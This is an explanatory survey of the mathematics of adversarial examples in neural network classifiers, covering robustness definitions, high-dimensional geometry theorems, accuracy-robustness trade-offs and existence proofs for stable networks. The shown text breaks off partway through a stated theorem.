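# The mathematical theory of neural networks without findable adversarial examples

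## Adversarial examples and what a theory must prove

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) shows a photograph that an 18-layer neural network correctly labels a peacock. Three different changes, each too faint for a person to see, make the network label it a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster respectively. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) credits the term to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and traces the underlying problem to earlier work on spam filters.

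Researchers have proposed many defences since then, and others have broken most of them. Nobody has a general method for building accurate networks in which an attacker cannot find such inputs. Judging how close mathematics has come to one is easier once we define exactly what a proof would have to establish.

### Classifiers, allowed changes and robust accuracy

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of labels. The input is a list of d numbers, called coordinates; for a photograph, they are the brightness values of the pixels. Most neural networks compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score.

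The perturbation set is the collection of changes δ that an attacker may add to x. Researchers usually choose a norm, which measures the size of a change, and allow every change up to some size ε. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l0 "norm" (not strictly a norm) counts how many coordinates changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses two typical sets: l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and of up to 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The second set allows every colour value to move by up to eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

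Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For a random input x with true label y,

RA(ε) = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ).

One minus this number is the robust risk. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) describes it geometrically as the probability that a random input lands in the region where the model is wrong, after that region is widened by ε on all sides. The widened region can be very large even when the original is tiny.

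Robust accuracy is hard to measure because its formula requires the classifier to be correct under every allowed change to an input. One change that causes an error is enough to show that an input fails this requirement, but when an attack finds no such change, a better attack still might. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and nearly all the measured figures for image classifiers are upper bounds of this kind.

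### The linear case

A linear classifier with two labels computes the score g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and picks the label by the sign of the score. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, for any x. An attacker who may change each coordinate by at most ε moves the score the most by changing every coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), written ε‖w‖₁.

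Suppose the input has 10,000 coordinates, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, each coordinate adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 1. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for the sign of each change, the overall change is just as large in every ℓp norm, but the contributions mostly cancel. A sum of N random signs is typically about √N in size, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much.

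Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument against earlier explanations based on the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. A linear model is also vulnerable if its input has enough coordinates. Smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes, so the argument also applies to networks, with the gradient of the score in place of w.

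Whether a shift of 1 does any damage also depends on the data, so the linear argument alone is not enough to decide it. Suppose each coordinate is the sum of independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 and a signal of size s, which has the same sign as the coordinate's weight for one class and the opposite sign for the other. The score then has standard deviation 1 and a mean of +100s for one class and −100s for the other. With s = 0.01, the classifier is right 84% of the time, and the attack reduces this to 50%. With the same dimension, weights and attack but s = 0.05, the scores are around +5 and −5, and moving them 1 closer to zero barely changes the accuracy.

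The factor of 100 between the best and the random change is √10,000, the square root of the number of dimensions, and this relation holds quite generally. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest route from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. A step of length 1 in a random direction advances only about 1/√d along that route, so a random change must be about √d times as long as the best one to reach the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result. If the attacker may search only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest successful change is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the best one.

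Their theorem extends to curved boundaries that are flat enough. For a single random direction and 10,000 coordinates, a ball more than 50,000 times as wide as the input's distance to the boundary must fit against the boundary on either side. This condition is strict, but the estimates matched the deep networks on which Fawzi and colleagues tried them. A model can thus withstand random noise even when a very small change to the input would produce a wrong answer, so tests with random noise are poor evidence of robustness.

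### Margin, Lipschitz constant and class stability

The robustness margin of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently:

h(x) = inf{ ‖x − z‖ : f(z) ≠ f(x) }.

An input counts towards robust accuracy if the model classifies it correctly and its margin exceeds ε (ignoring the borderline case where the two are equal). The margin depends on the norm, so it makes little sense to call a model robust without naming the norm. In the linear example, an input with score 0.5 has an l2 margin of 0.5 but an l-infinity margin of 0.005. If attacks are instead measured by the number of coordinates changed, and all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, an attacker must change at least 50 of them, because each can move the score by at most 0.01.

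For a network nobody can usually compute the margin directly, so theorists bound it with the Lipschitz constant of the score. This is the smallest L for which

|g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖ for all x and z.

If the score at x is g(x), its sign cannot flip within a distance of |g(x)|/L, so the margin is at least that large. With more than two labels, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up takes the place of |g(x)|, as *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) explains. Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices and the steepest slopes of its activation functions gives an upper bound on L. This bound can be very loose. Ten matrices of norm 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change by nearly that much.

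A small Lipschitz constant means nothing by itself. Multiply the score by 1,000 and every label stays the same while L grows a thousandfold, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, point out; only the ratio |g(x)|/L carries information. Nor can one apply the constant to the labels themselves. A function that jumps from one label to another has no finite Lipschitz constant on a connected domain, so by that measure all classifiers are equally bad. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, introduced class stability to get around this. They add up the margin over the whole input domain. von Berg and colleagues average it over the data distribution instead, so that regions where no data fall do not count:

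S(f) = E[ h(x) ].

Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the classifier return the sign of x. The average margin is 1/2. Now flip the label at just two points, 0.5 and −0.5. Accuracy does not change, because a random input hits those points with probability zero, but the average margin drops to 3/16. (Liu and Hansen, who use this pair of functions as an example, also offer a second definition that disregards such isolated points.)

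Class stability is an average, so it can also hide large differences in margin between inputs. A classifier with margin 2 on half its inputs and nearly 0 on the rest has a class stability of about 1, as does one with margin 1 everywhere. Against changes of size 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of at most 50%, while the second loses no accuracy. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats the minimum margin and the average margin as separate quantities with a trade-off between them.

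### Which true label counts

Under the definition used so far, an attack succeeds when the model's answer f(x′) on the changed input x′ differs from c(x), the true label of the original input x. An alternative definition requires f(x′) to differ from c(x′), the true label of the changed input. Gourdeau and colleagues call the corresponding risks "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". The choice can matter greatly in general, but it makes no difference for most photographs, because a faint change does not alter what they show.

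Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the inputs are bit strings and the true label records whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping one bit changes the true label, so a perfect classifier, f = c, changes its answer too. Under the first definition, every input therefore has an adversarial example one flip away and the robust risk is 1, whereas under the second there are no adversarial examples at any distance.

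The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, computed both risks for rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the true rule involves 10 bits, the learned rule involves the same 10 plus 90 more, and the attacker can flip up to 11 bits. On random strings both rules nearly always answer no, and they disagree about once in a thousand. Under the first definition, fooling the model on an input whose true label is no requires setting all 100 bits to 1, which takes about 50 flips on a typical string, so the risk stays near 0.001. Under the second definition, the attacker can set the 10 relevant bits to 1, so that the true answer becomes yes, and make sure that one of the other 90 is 0, so that the model still answers no. This takes at most 11 flips on any input, so the risk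 is 1.

The second definition seems closer to what people mean by a mistake, and both groups prefer it for theory, but it requires true labels for inputs that nobody has labelled. Experiments use the first because it needs only the label of the original input. The first definition becomes unreasonable once the allowed changes are large enough to alter the true label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the allowed changes cover the whole input space, the best classifier under this definition is constant. The two definitions agree whenever no allowed change alters the true label, but otherwise a theorem proved under one may not hold under the other.

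### Finding is harder than existing

All the definitions up to here concern whether a bad input exists. An attacker has to produce it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, write this down as a game, in the style of cryptography:

1. A challenger draws training examples and trains a classifier f.
2. The challenger draws a fresh input x with its label y and hands both to the attacker.
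3. The attacker, who can query f and draw more data, returns an input x′.

The attacker wins if x′ is within the allowed distance of x and f(x′) ≠ y. (In the full version, the model may also refuse to answer, and the attacker loses if the model refuses a changed input.) The adversarial risk is the highest chance of winning among all attackers in a given class.

If the class contains every attacker, including those with unlimited computing time, some attacker will find a winning input whenever one exists, so the risk is exactly one minus the robust accuracy. If the class contains only attackers with realistic computing time, the risk may be lower, because some inputs have adversarial examples that these attackers cannot find. Garg and colleagues used cryptographic signatures to build an artificial problem in which the difference is large.

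The claim that no adversarial example can be found covers all feasible algorithms, including those nobody has invented yet, while the claim that none exists is about a single function. A huge search space is no protection on its own. The linear example has 2^10,000 possible sign patterns, but the attacker can read the best one off the weights. Hiding the weights may not help much either. For the bit rules above, an attacker who sees only answers can recover the whole rule with one query per bit, by submitting strings of ones with a single 0 in a different position each time.

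The attacker's access to the program can still matter. In the example with two flipped points, an attacker who tries random inputs will never hit 0.5, but one who reads the program will see it at once. A claim that adversarial examples are not findable must therefore state how much time the attacker has and what they can see.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The most direct attempt to build a robust model is adversarial training, which means training on the worst allowed change to each example. With θ for the network's parameters and Δ for the perturbation set, the problem is

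min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer minimises the resulting worst-case loss. For a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, the inner problem has an exact solution under l-infinity changes. The strongest attack of size ε lowers y·g(x) by ε‖w‖₁, so the trainer can include this reduction in the loss and minimise the worst case directly.

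No such formula is available for a deep network. The trainer instead runs an attack, typically a few steps up the gradient of the loss, and trains on the input it finds. The resulting loss can be lower than the true worst case, and training may reduce it by making that attack fail while other bad inputs remain. Robey also questions this setup and argues for a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker's objective is no longer the exact opposite of the trainer's. Either way, the formula defines a goal but does not guarantee that training reaches it, or that a network that does well on the training examples will do well on new ones.

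### Six requirements

A full theory of networks without findable adversarial examples would have to supply six things. Most existing theorems supply one or two of them, each under its own assumptions, and results with incompatible assumptions cannot simply be combined.

1. A definition of allowed changes that fits the task. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many coordinates by far more than 8/255 and yet alter nothing that a person cares about. In the parity problem even the smallest change alters the truth. A proof for the wrong perturbation set protects against the wrong attacker.

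2. A network that meets the definition. Liu and Hansen proved that for any measurable classification function on a closed and bounded domain there is a neural network with almost the same labels and almost the same class stability. They leave open how to compute it.

3. Enough data to learn it. A good network may exist while the training examples are too few to single it out. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, showed that for a broad set of tasks relatively few examples suffice, provided the learner may take exponential time.

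4. A training algorithm that reaches it in feasible time. The same paper constructs tasks where robust learning is computationally intractable even though ordinary learning is easy. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, found a related obstacle: for certain problems, training with a fixed architecture gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable ones exist.

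5. A proof that attacks fail. It can show that no allowed change alters the answer, or that no feasible search finds one that does. Surviving the attacks known today shows neither, and good average behaviour is weaker still. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that average-case arguments give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states, and lists worst-case robustness among its open problems.

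6. Assumptions that hold for real data. Many theorems concern random bits, or points spread evenly over a sphere. Diochnos and colleagues state plainly that their own limits on robustness do not cover distributions that generate images or voices, and Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation. The gap affects encouraging theorems as much as discouraging ones: a network proved safe on random bits may be unsafe on photographs, and a problem proved hopeless on the sphere may be solvable for them.

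## Proofs from high-dimensional geometry

When inputs have thousands of coordinates, every classifier may have adversarial examples, however well it is trained. Several theorems from 2018 prove this for particular kinds of data. They rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial probability. The inputs that a model assigns to other classes usually form such a set, so nearly every input is close to one of them.

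### Random points on a sphere

The survey by Bastounis and colleagues contains a simple example. Draw points uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and let the class be the sign of the first coordinate, x₁. The boundary between the classes is then the equator, x₁ = 0. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/n. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold is at most its average divided by the threshold. Hence

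P( |x₁| ≥ t ) = P( x₁² ≥ t² ) ≤ 1/(n t²).

For n = 10,000 and t = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1/100, so at least 99% of the points lie within 0.1 of the boundary, although two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. Markov's inequality is very crude here, because x₁ is close to normal with standard deviation 1/√n = 0.01, which puts about 95% of the points within 0.02 of the boundary.

So a tiny change can flip the answer of even a perfect classifier. But as in the parity problem, when a point crosses the equator, its true class changes too. The perfect classifier's robust risk is therefore near 1 under one definition of an adversarial example and zero under the other. The same ambiguity affects some of the stronger theorems.

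### Why the shape of the boundary does not help

The equator is an unusually simple boundary, and one might hope that a cleverer one would leave more room. Isoperimetric inequalities rule this out. Take any set that covers at least half the sphere, and add every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. The enlarged set is smallest when the original set is a half-sphere, and even then it covers at least

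1 − √(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

of the sphere. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.03, this is more than 99%.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this inequality to prove a theorem about classifiers. If a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to some class, the rest covers at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere lies within ε of the rest. Call a member of the class safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε alters the label. Only members in the small remainder of the sphere are safe. If the density of the class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, a random member is safe with probability at most V times the fraction of the sphere in that remainder. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier was built or trained.

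Images fit better in a cube, with each pixel between 0 and 1, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result there. Let U be the highest value of the class's density, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Under l2 changes of size ε, the chance that a random member of the class is safe is at most

U · exp( −2πε² ) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 0.03%. A change of size 1 is the same size as turning one pixel from black to white, whereas two random points in a 10,000-dimensional cube are about 41 apart. A separate bound covers attackers who can change only a few pixels. If U = 1, changing 250 of the 10,000 pixels is enough for the attack to succeed on all but 0.4% of inputs.

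The cube theorem is much weaker for l-infinity changes, which most image experiments use. The bound is the same as for l2, but only values of ε well below 1 are interesting here, and at 8/255 the formula gives a number above 1, which is uninformative. A better proof could not remove this weakness entirely. For example, if the two classes are the halves of the cube with x₁ below and above 1/2, an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to 8/255 can flip only about 6% of the points, in any dimension.

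Isoperimetric arguments have since spread to other settings. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses inequalities for groups of rotations to study convolutional networks with random weights. The law of robustness, which concerns the model size needed for robustness, also assumes isoperimetry.

### How much depends on the density

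The cube theorem gives small perturbations only if U is not too large. Suppose a class is uniform on a smaller cube that covers half the range of each of 10,000 pixels. Its density there is 2^10,000, and the bound becomes informative only at ε ≈ 33, which is more than the typical distance between two random members of the class, about 20. Real images are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

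Shafahi and colleagues showed that the number of pixels does not by itself determine how robust a classifier can be. They considered enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness in l2 grows by a factor of exactly b. The length of the image vector grows by the same factor, so the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image does not change. Ordinary training did produce less robust classifiers on the enlarged digits, which they attributed to the training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates, and found the photographs far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They explain this by saying that the photographs are more varied and so have a lower U, though they add that nobody can know the true density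 of real images.

### Errors on concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which the two classes do not touch. One class is uniform on a sphere of radius 1, the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Suppose a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere. The average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is then at most of the order of

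Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, this expression is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, and 0.21 at an error rate of one in a million. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold thus only doubles the distance. All points on the inner sphere have the same true label, so these are genuine mistakes under either definition of an adversarial example.

A classifier can escape the theorem only by making no errors at all. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) divides the literature into results that require some ordinary test error and results that apply even to error-free classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues found that eliminating all errors is possible but difficult. They trained a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which is perfect exactly when 500 coefficients all lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With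 an unlimited supply of fresh examples, training reached a perfect solution. With a million examples, more than 300 of the coefficients fell outside this range, and an attack found errors even though 20 million random test points had revealed none.

Other methods may do better on this problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. The usual rule of copying the label of the nearest training point fails because, for an input on the outer sphere, that nearest point usually belongs to the inner one.

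### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that each image is g(z), where z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers and g is a smooth function. Many image generators work this way. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, and suppose no class has more than half the probability. For any classifier, the share of images whose label some l2 change of size η can alter is at least

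1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η²/(2L²) ).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average norm matches that of z, that average is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2 is therefore 2% of a typical image's norm when d is 10,000 and 20% when d is 100. These percentages do not depend on the number of pixels.

This theorem applies even to perfect classifiers, because it concerns any change of answer, whether or not the change is an error. The generator g could also have produced the altered image, so the image need not look unnatural. If the classifier is human judgement, the theorem implies that most images have a close neighbour that people would label differently. Fawzi and colleagues treat this conclusion as a test of their own assumption, and accept that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images do not come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

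### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

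With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

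No other classifier gets around this. Consider an attacked input whose x₁ is still correct while its weak features point to the other class. Inputs just like it arise naturally from the other class, in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must label at least four fifths of these natural cases correctly, which means trusting the weak features over x₁. It then gets at least four fifths of the attacked inputs wrong. In general, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

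δ · p/(1 − p),

which is 19δ here. An accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and an accuracy of 96% allows at most 76%.

Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the only robust feature is sometimes wrong, and the information needed to correct it comes from many features whose individual signals are smaller than the allowed change. If the robust feature were always right (p = 1), the conflict would vanish. More training data would not help, since even the best possible classifier for this distribution is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST, where adding weakly informative pixels raised ordinary accuracy but reduced robustness.

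### What the theorems assume

| Result | Data | Norm | Size of a successful change | Attack algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Sphere or cube, density not too high | Several | About 1/√n on the sphere; constant in l2 on the cube, whose diameter is √n | No |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres, model makes some errors | l2 | About 1/√n | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of d normal numbers | l2 | About 2L, against an image norm of √d | No |
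| Tsipras and colleagues | One reliable feature, many weak ones | l-infinity | 2η, of order 1/√d | Yes |

The last column follows the survey by Bastounis and colleagues, which compares the assumptions of twelve results. All of these results that cover arbitrary classifiers assume that the attacked inputs are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. Those that allow arbitrary inputs restrict the classifier, for example to a linear one or to a network with random weights.

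The three isoperimetric theorems also don't show how to find the inputs whose existence they prove. Polynomial-time attacks are known for some concentrated distributions, but they require separate proofs.

### Do real images meet these assumptions?

There is some evidence that image classes are well separated, unlike the classes in the sphere example or the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest l-infinity distance between training images with different labels. It was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where attacks typically use perturbations of 0.1 and 0.031. After they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, it was 0.094 for SVHN (house-number photographs), against a typical attack of 0.031, and 0.180 for a reduced version of ImageNet, against 0.005.

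They also proved that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, define the score

g(x) = [ distance from x to class − minus distance from x to class + ] / 2r.

The score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 on every real input. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r, so the sign cannot flip within a distance r of any such input. For CIFAR-10 this would give r = 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual attack.

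The argument is weakest in its step from a sample to the distribution. In high dimensions, random points lie far apart even when the classes touch. In a sample from the sphere example, the classes would be about 1.4 apart, though nearly all the points lie within 0.03 of the boundary. Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 points from their inner sphere in 500 dimensions and found no two closer than 1.25, while a trained network had errors at an average distance of 0.18. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not settle whether the classes are separated in the full distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim.

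A second, mostly indirect line of evidence concerns intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data can vary. Gilmer and colleagues found that the variation in MNIST lies largely along a few directions, and Fawzi and colleagues modelled CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, with a generator that takes only 100 numbers as input. If images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, their density U is infinite and the cube theorem gives no useful bound.

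A classifier is not safe just because its data lie on a surface of low intrinsic dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that many directions lead off such a surface, and a model can classify points on it well while misclassifying points just beside it. In principle, a classifier can remedy this by giving every input the label of the nearest image on the surface. Fawzi and colleagues showed that its margin against arbitrary changes is then at least half its margin against changes that stay on the surface. This requires knowing the surface and finding the nearest point on it.

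Another reply is that the theorems still apply within the surface, with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of pixels. The bound of Fawzi and colleagues already has this form. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which makes the density finite again. But a lower dimension gives much weaker results. When a sphere's dimension drops from 10,000 to 100, the distance that reaches 99% of points grows from 0.03 to 0.3. Concentration still implies that a nearby input with another label exists, but it no longer implies that people would fail to notice the change.

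Human vision is perhaps the best argument that robust classifiers exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that people provide the labels that count as correct, and that small perturbations do not affect their perception. Tsipras and colleagues object that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models exploit fragile features that people ignore. Robustness may therefore conflict with the last few per cent of accuracy, but that does not make it plausible that a classifier must mistake a peacock for a toaster after an invisible change. Human vision does not, however, tell us how to train a network to match it.

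Networks are also much less robust in practice than these proofs allow, though geometry may still limit robustness on images like those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images, with an average l2 distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. A real network with 0.7% error had an average distance of only 1.3, so no theorem based on the error rate alone could explain its fragility. For CIFAR-10, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues implies that a change of at most 10% of the typical image norm is enough to alter the classification of a quarter of images. An adversarially trained network failed on a quarter of images at 0.2% of the norm, and an ordinary network at about 0.02%.

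### Two papers from 2026

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, develops a general framework for data on a low-dimensional surface. Each data point has an "escape energy", the size of the smallest allowed change that moves it to the decision boundary. Escape energy generalises the robustness margin, and the theory describes how the share of vulnerable data grows as the attacker is able to make larger changes. Huang distinguishes whether an escape exists from whether a particular attack can reach it, but describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic, so it does not determine what an attacker can find.

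The other paper, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), attracted more attention. It compares a neural network with the best possible classifier for the same data. A leading machine-learning conference accepted it for 2026, and in February 2026 the University of Iowa (2026) announced the result as mathematical evidence that deep neural networks are "fundamentally limited" on high-dimensional data.

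The basic theorem concerns d random points in d dimensions, with standard normal coordinates and a different label for each point. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one withstands any l2 change up to half that distance, or about 71 for d = 10,000. With high probability, a change whose size does not grow with d can fool a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for each point's correct label and 0 for every other label. The network's robustness is therefore about 1/√d of what is possible.

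This is because the score for one label must be zero at the other d − 1 points, and only one direction in the space is perpendicular to all of them. The score can therefore depend only on an input's component in that direction. That label's own point has length about 100, but its component in that direction is only about 1, and an attacker needs to change little besides that component. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. They proved a similar result for two classes with 2^d points in total.

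These theorems cover networks that have only linear layers and fit the data exactly. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues rely on a first-order approximation near a given input, and they get the factor of √d by treating the network's gradients as random. In their experiments with 12 coordinates, small nonlinear networks withstood changes about a third as large as the best classifier could, and they report that networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet also fit the theory. The proofs identify one way a network can become fragile, but they do not establish the general limit on deep networks that the announcement suggests. Unlike in the inevitability theorems, a robust classifier exists in this setting, but the network fails to match it.

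## Proofs that stable networks exist but training misses them

The linear networks that Gao and colleagues studied are far less robust than the most robust classifier for their data. Larger nonlinear networks could in principle be almost as robust as that classifier, and several theorems show that accurate and stable networks exist for very general classification problems. Other theorems identify obstacles to finding such networks, but under conditions that ordinary training rarely meets.

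### Universal approximation

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. According to the universal approximation theorem, networks whose activation function is continuous and not a polynomial can approximate every continuous function as closely as one likes on any closed and bounded region.

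The theorem does not apply directly to a classifier's labels, which jump at the decision boundary, but it does apply to a continuous score, such as the one Yang and colleagues defined for classes at least 2r apart. Some network stays within 1/2 of this score throughout the cube, which reduces the distance over which the sign is guaranteed from r to r/2. For CIFAR-10 photographs, this reduced distance is 0.053, still more than the usual attack size. If the separation holds for all such photographs, not only those in the dataset, an accurate and stable network for them exists.

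This argument gives no method for finding the network. Computing the score would require the distance from an input to every possible image of each class. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of neurons. Training supplies labels at only a finite number of points, and many other functions fit those labels equally well.

### Stable networks without separated classes

In a 2024 preprint, Liu and Hansen dropped the assumption that the classes are separated. They proved that for any classification function with finitely many labels and any ε > 0, some network correctly labels every point in a closed and bounded region, except possibly points within ε of the true decision boundary.

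The proof gives each label its own score. At a point x, the score for the true label is the distance from x to the boundary, and all the other scores are zero. These scores are continuous, so some network approximates them to within ε/2. If ε = 0.1 and x is more than 0.1 from the boundary, the true label's score is above 0.1. The network's score for that label is then above 0.05 and its other scores are below 0.05, so the network picks the right label.

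The network is therefore nearly as stable as the true labels allow. If an input lies 0.5 from the boundary, any change smaller than 0.4 leaves it more than 0.1 from the boundary with the same true label, so the network still classifies it correctly.

The network can have either a single hidden layer with an unlimited number of neurons, or unlimited depth with at most d + q + 2 neurons per layer, where d is the number of coordinates and q the number of labels. For CIFAR-10, this limit is 3,084 neurons per layer. The scores in the proof have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Liu and Hansen remark that training usually does not converge to them, because the loss compares the network's output with the labels, not with distances to the boundary.

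Their other main theorem shows that a network can nearly match the true labels and their class stability, with accuracy measured by volume. The network's errors can be confined to an arbitrarily small volume, and it can also match the true labels exactly at any finite list of points with a positive margin. Volume is a weak standard for images. If images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, they have no volume, so a network could mislabel every image outside the finite list and still satisfy the bound. The theorem about points more than ε from the boundary does not have this weakness.

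Liu and Hansen leave open how to compute these networks. On an unbounded domain, the right network may depend on the input, and they call it a big open problem whether an algorithm could find it for each input. They think the brittleness of modern AI cannot be resolved without answering this question.

### Why a small network needs a shortcut

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić construct problems where networks of a given size must be either inaccurate or unstable. Their simplest example needs only two coordinates, so it does not depend on high dimension.

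The true label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁, and alternates in stripes. Points with x₁ between 1/2 and 1 have label 0, those between 1/3 and 1/2 have label 1, those between 1/4 and 1/3 have label 0, and so on. The stripes get thinner towards zero, and the k-th is about 1/k² wide. The data consist of one point in each stripe, at x₁ = 1/(k + ½). The second coordinate, x₂, is a tiny number δ for points with label 1 and zero for those with label 0.

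A network of any size can compute x₂/δ, which equals the true label at every data point. But if an attacker subtracts δ from x₂, each output of 1 becomes 0, although the true label has not changed. The network could instead use x₁, which is reliable, but it would then have to reproduce the stripes.

A small network cannot reproduce many stripes. Along the line x₂ = 0, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. A hidden layer of N neurons multiplies the number of pieces by at most N + 1, so with hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … neurons there are at most

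M = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…

pieces. On each piece the output only rises or only falls, so it can cross the threshold between the labels once at most. With 10 neurons in a single hidden layer there are at most 11 pieces. Among 33 points with alternating labels, at least three neighbouring points must then share a piece, and the network gets at least one of them wrong.

### The instability theorem

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić turn this into a theorem about random samples. Choose any attack size ε and any failure probability p. There are then infinitely many distributions of the kind just described for which, if the sample is large enough, the following three statements hold together with probability above 1 − p:

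1. Some network of the given size minimises the training loss and labels every training and validation example correctly.
2. For every network of that size, at least q of these examples have an adversarial example within distance ε. One and the same change works for all q, and it alters at most two coordinates.
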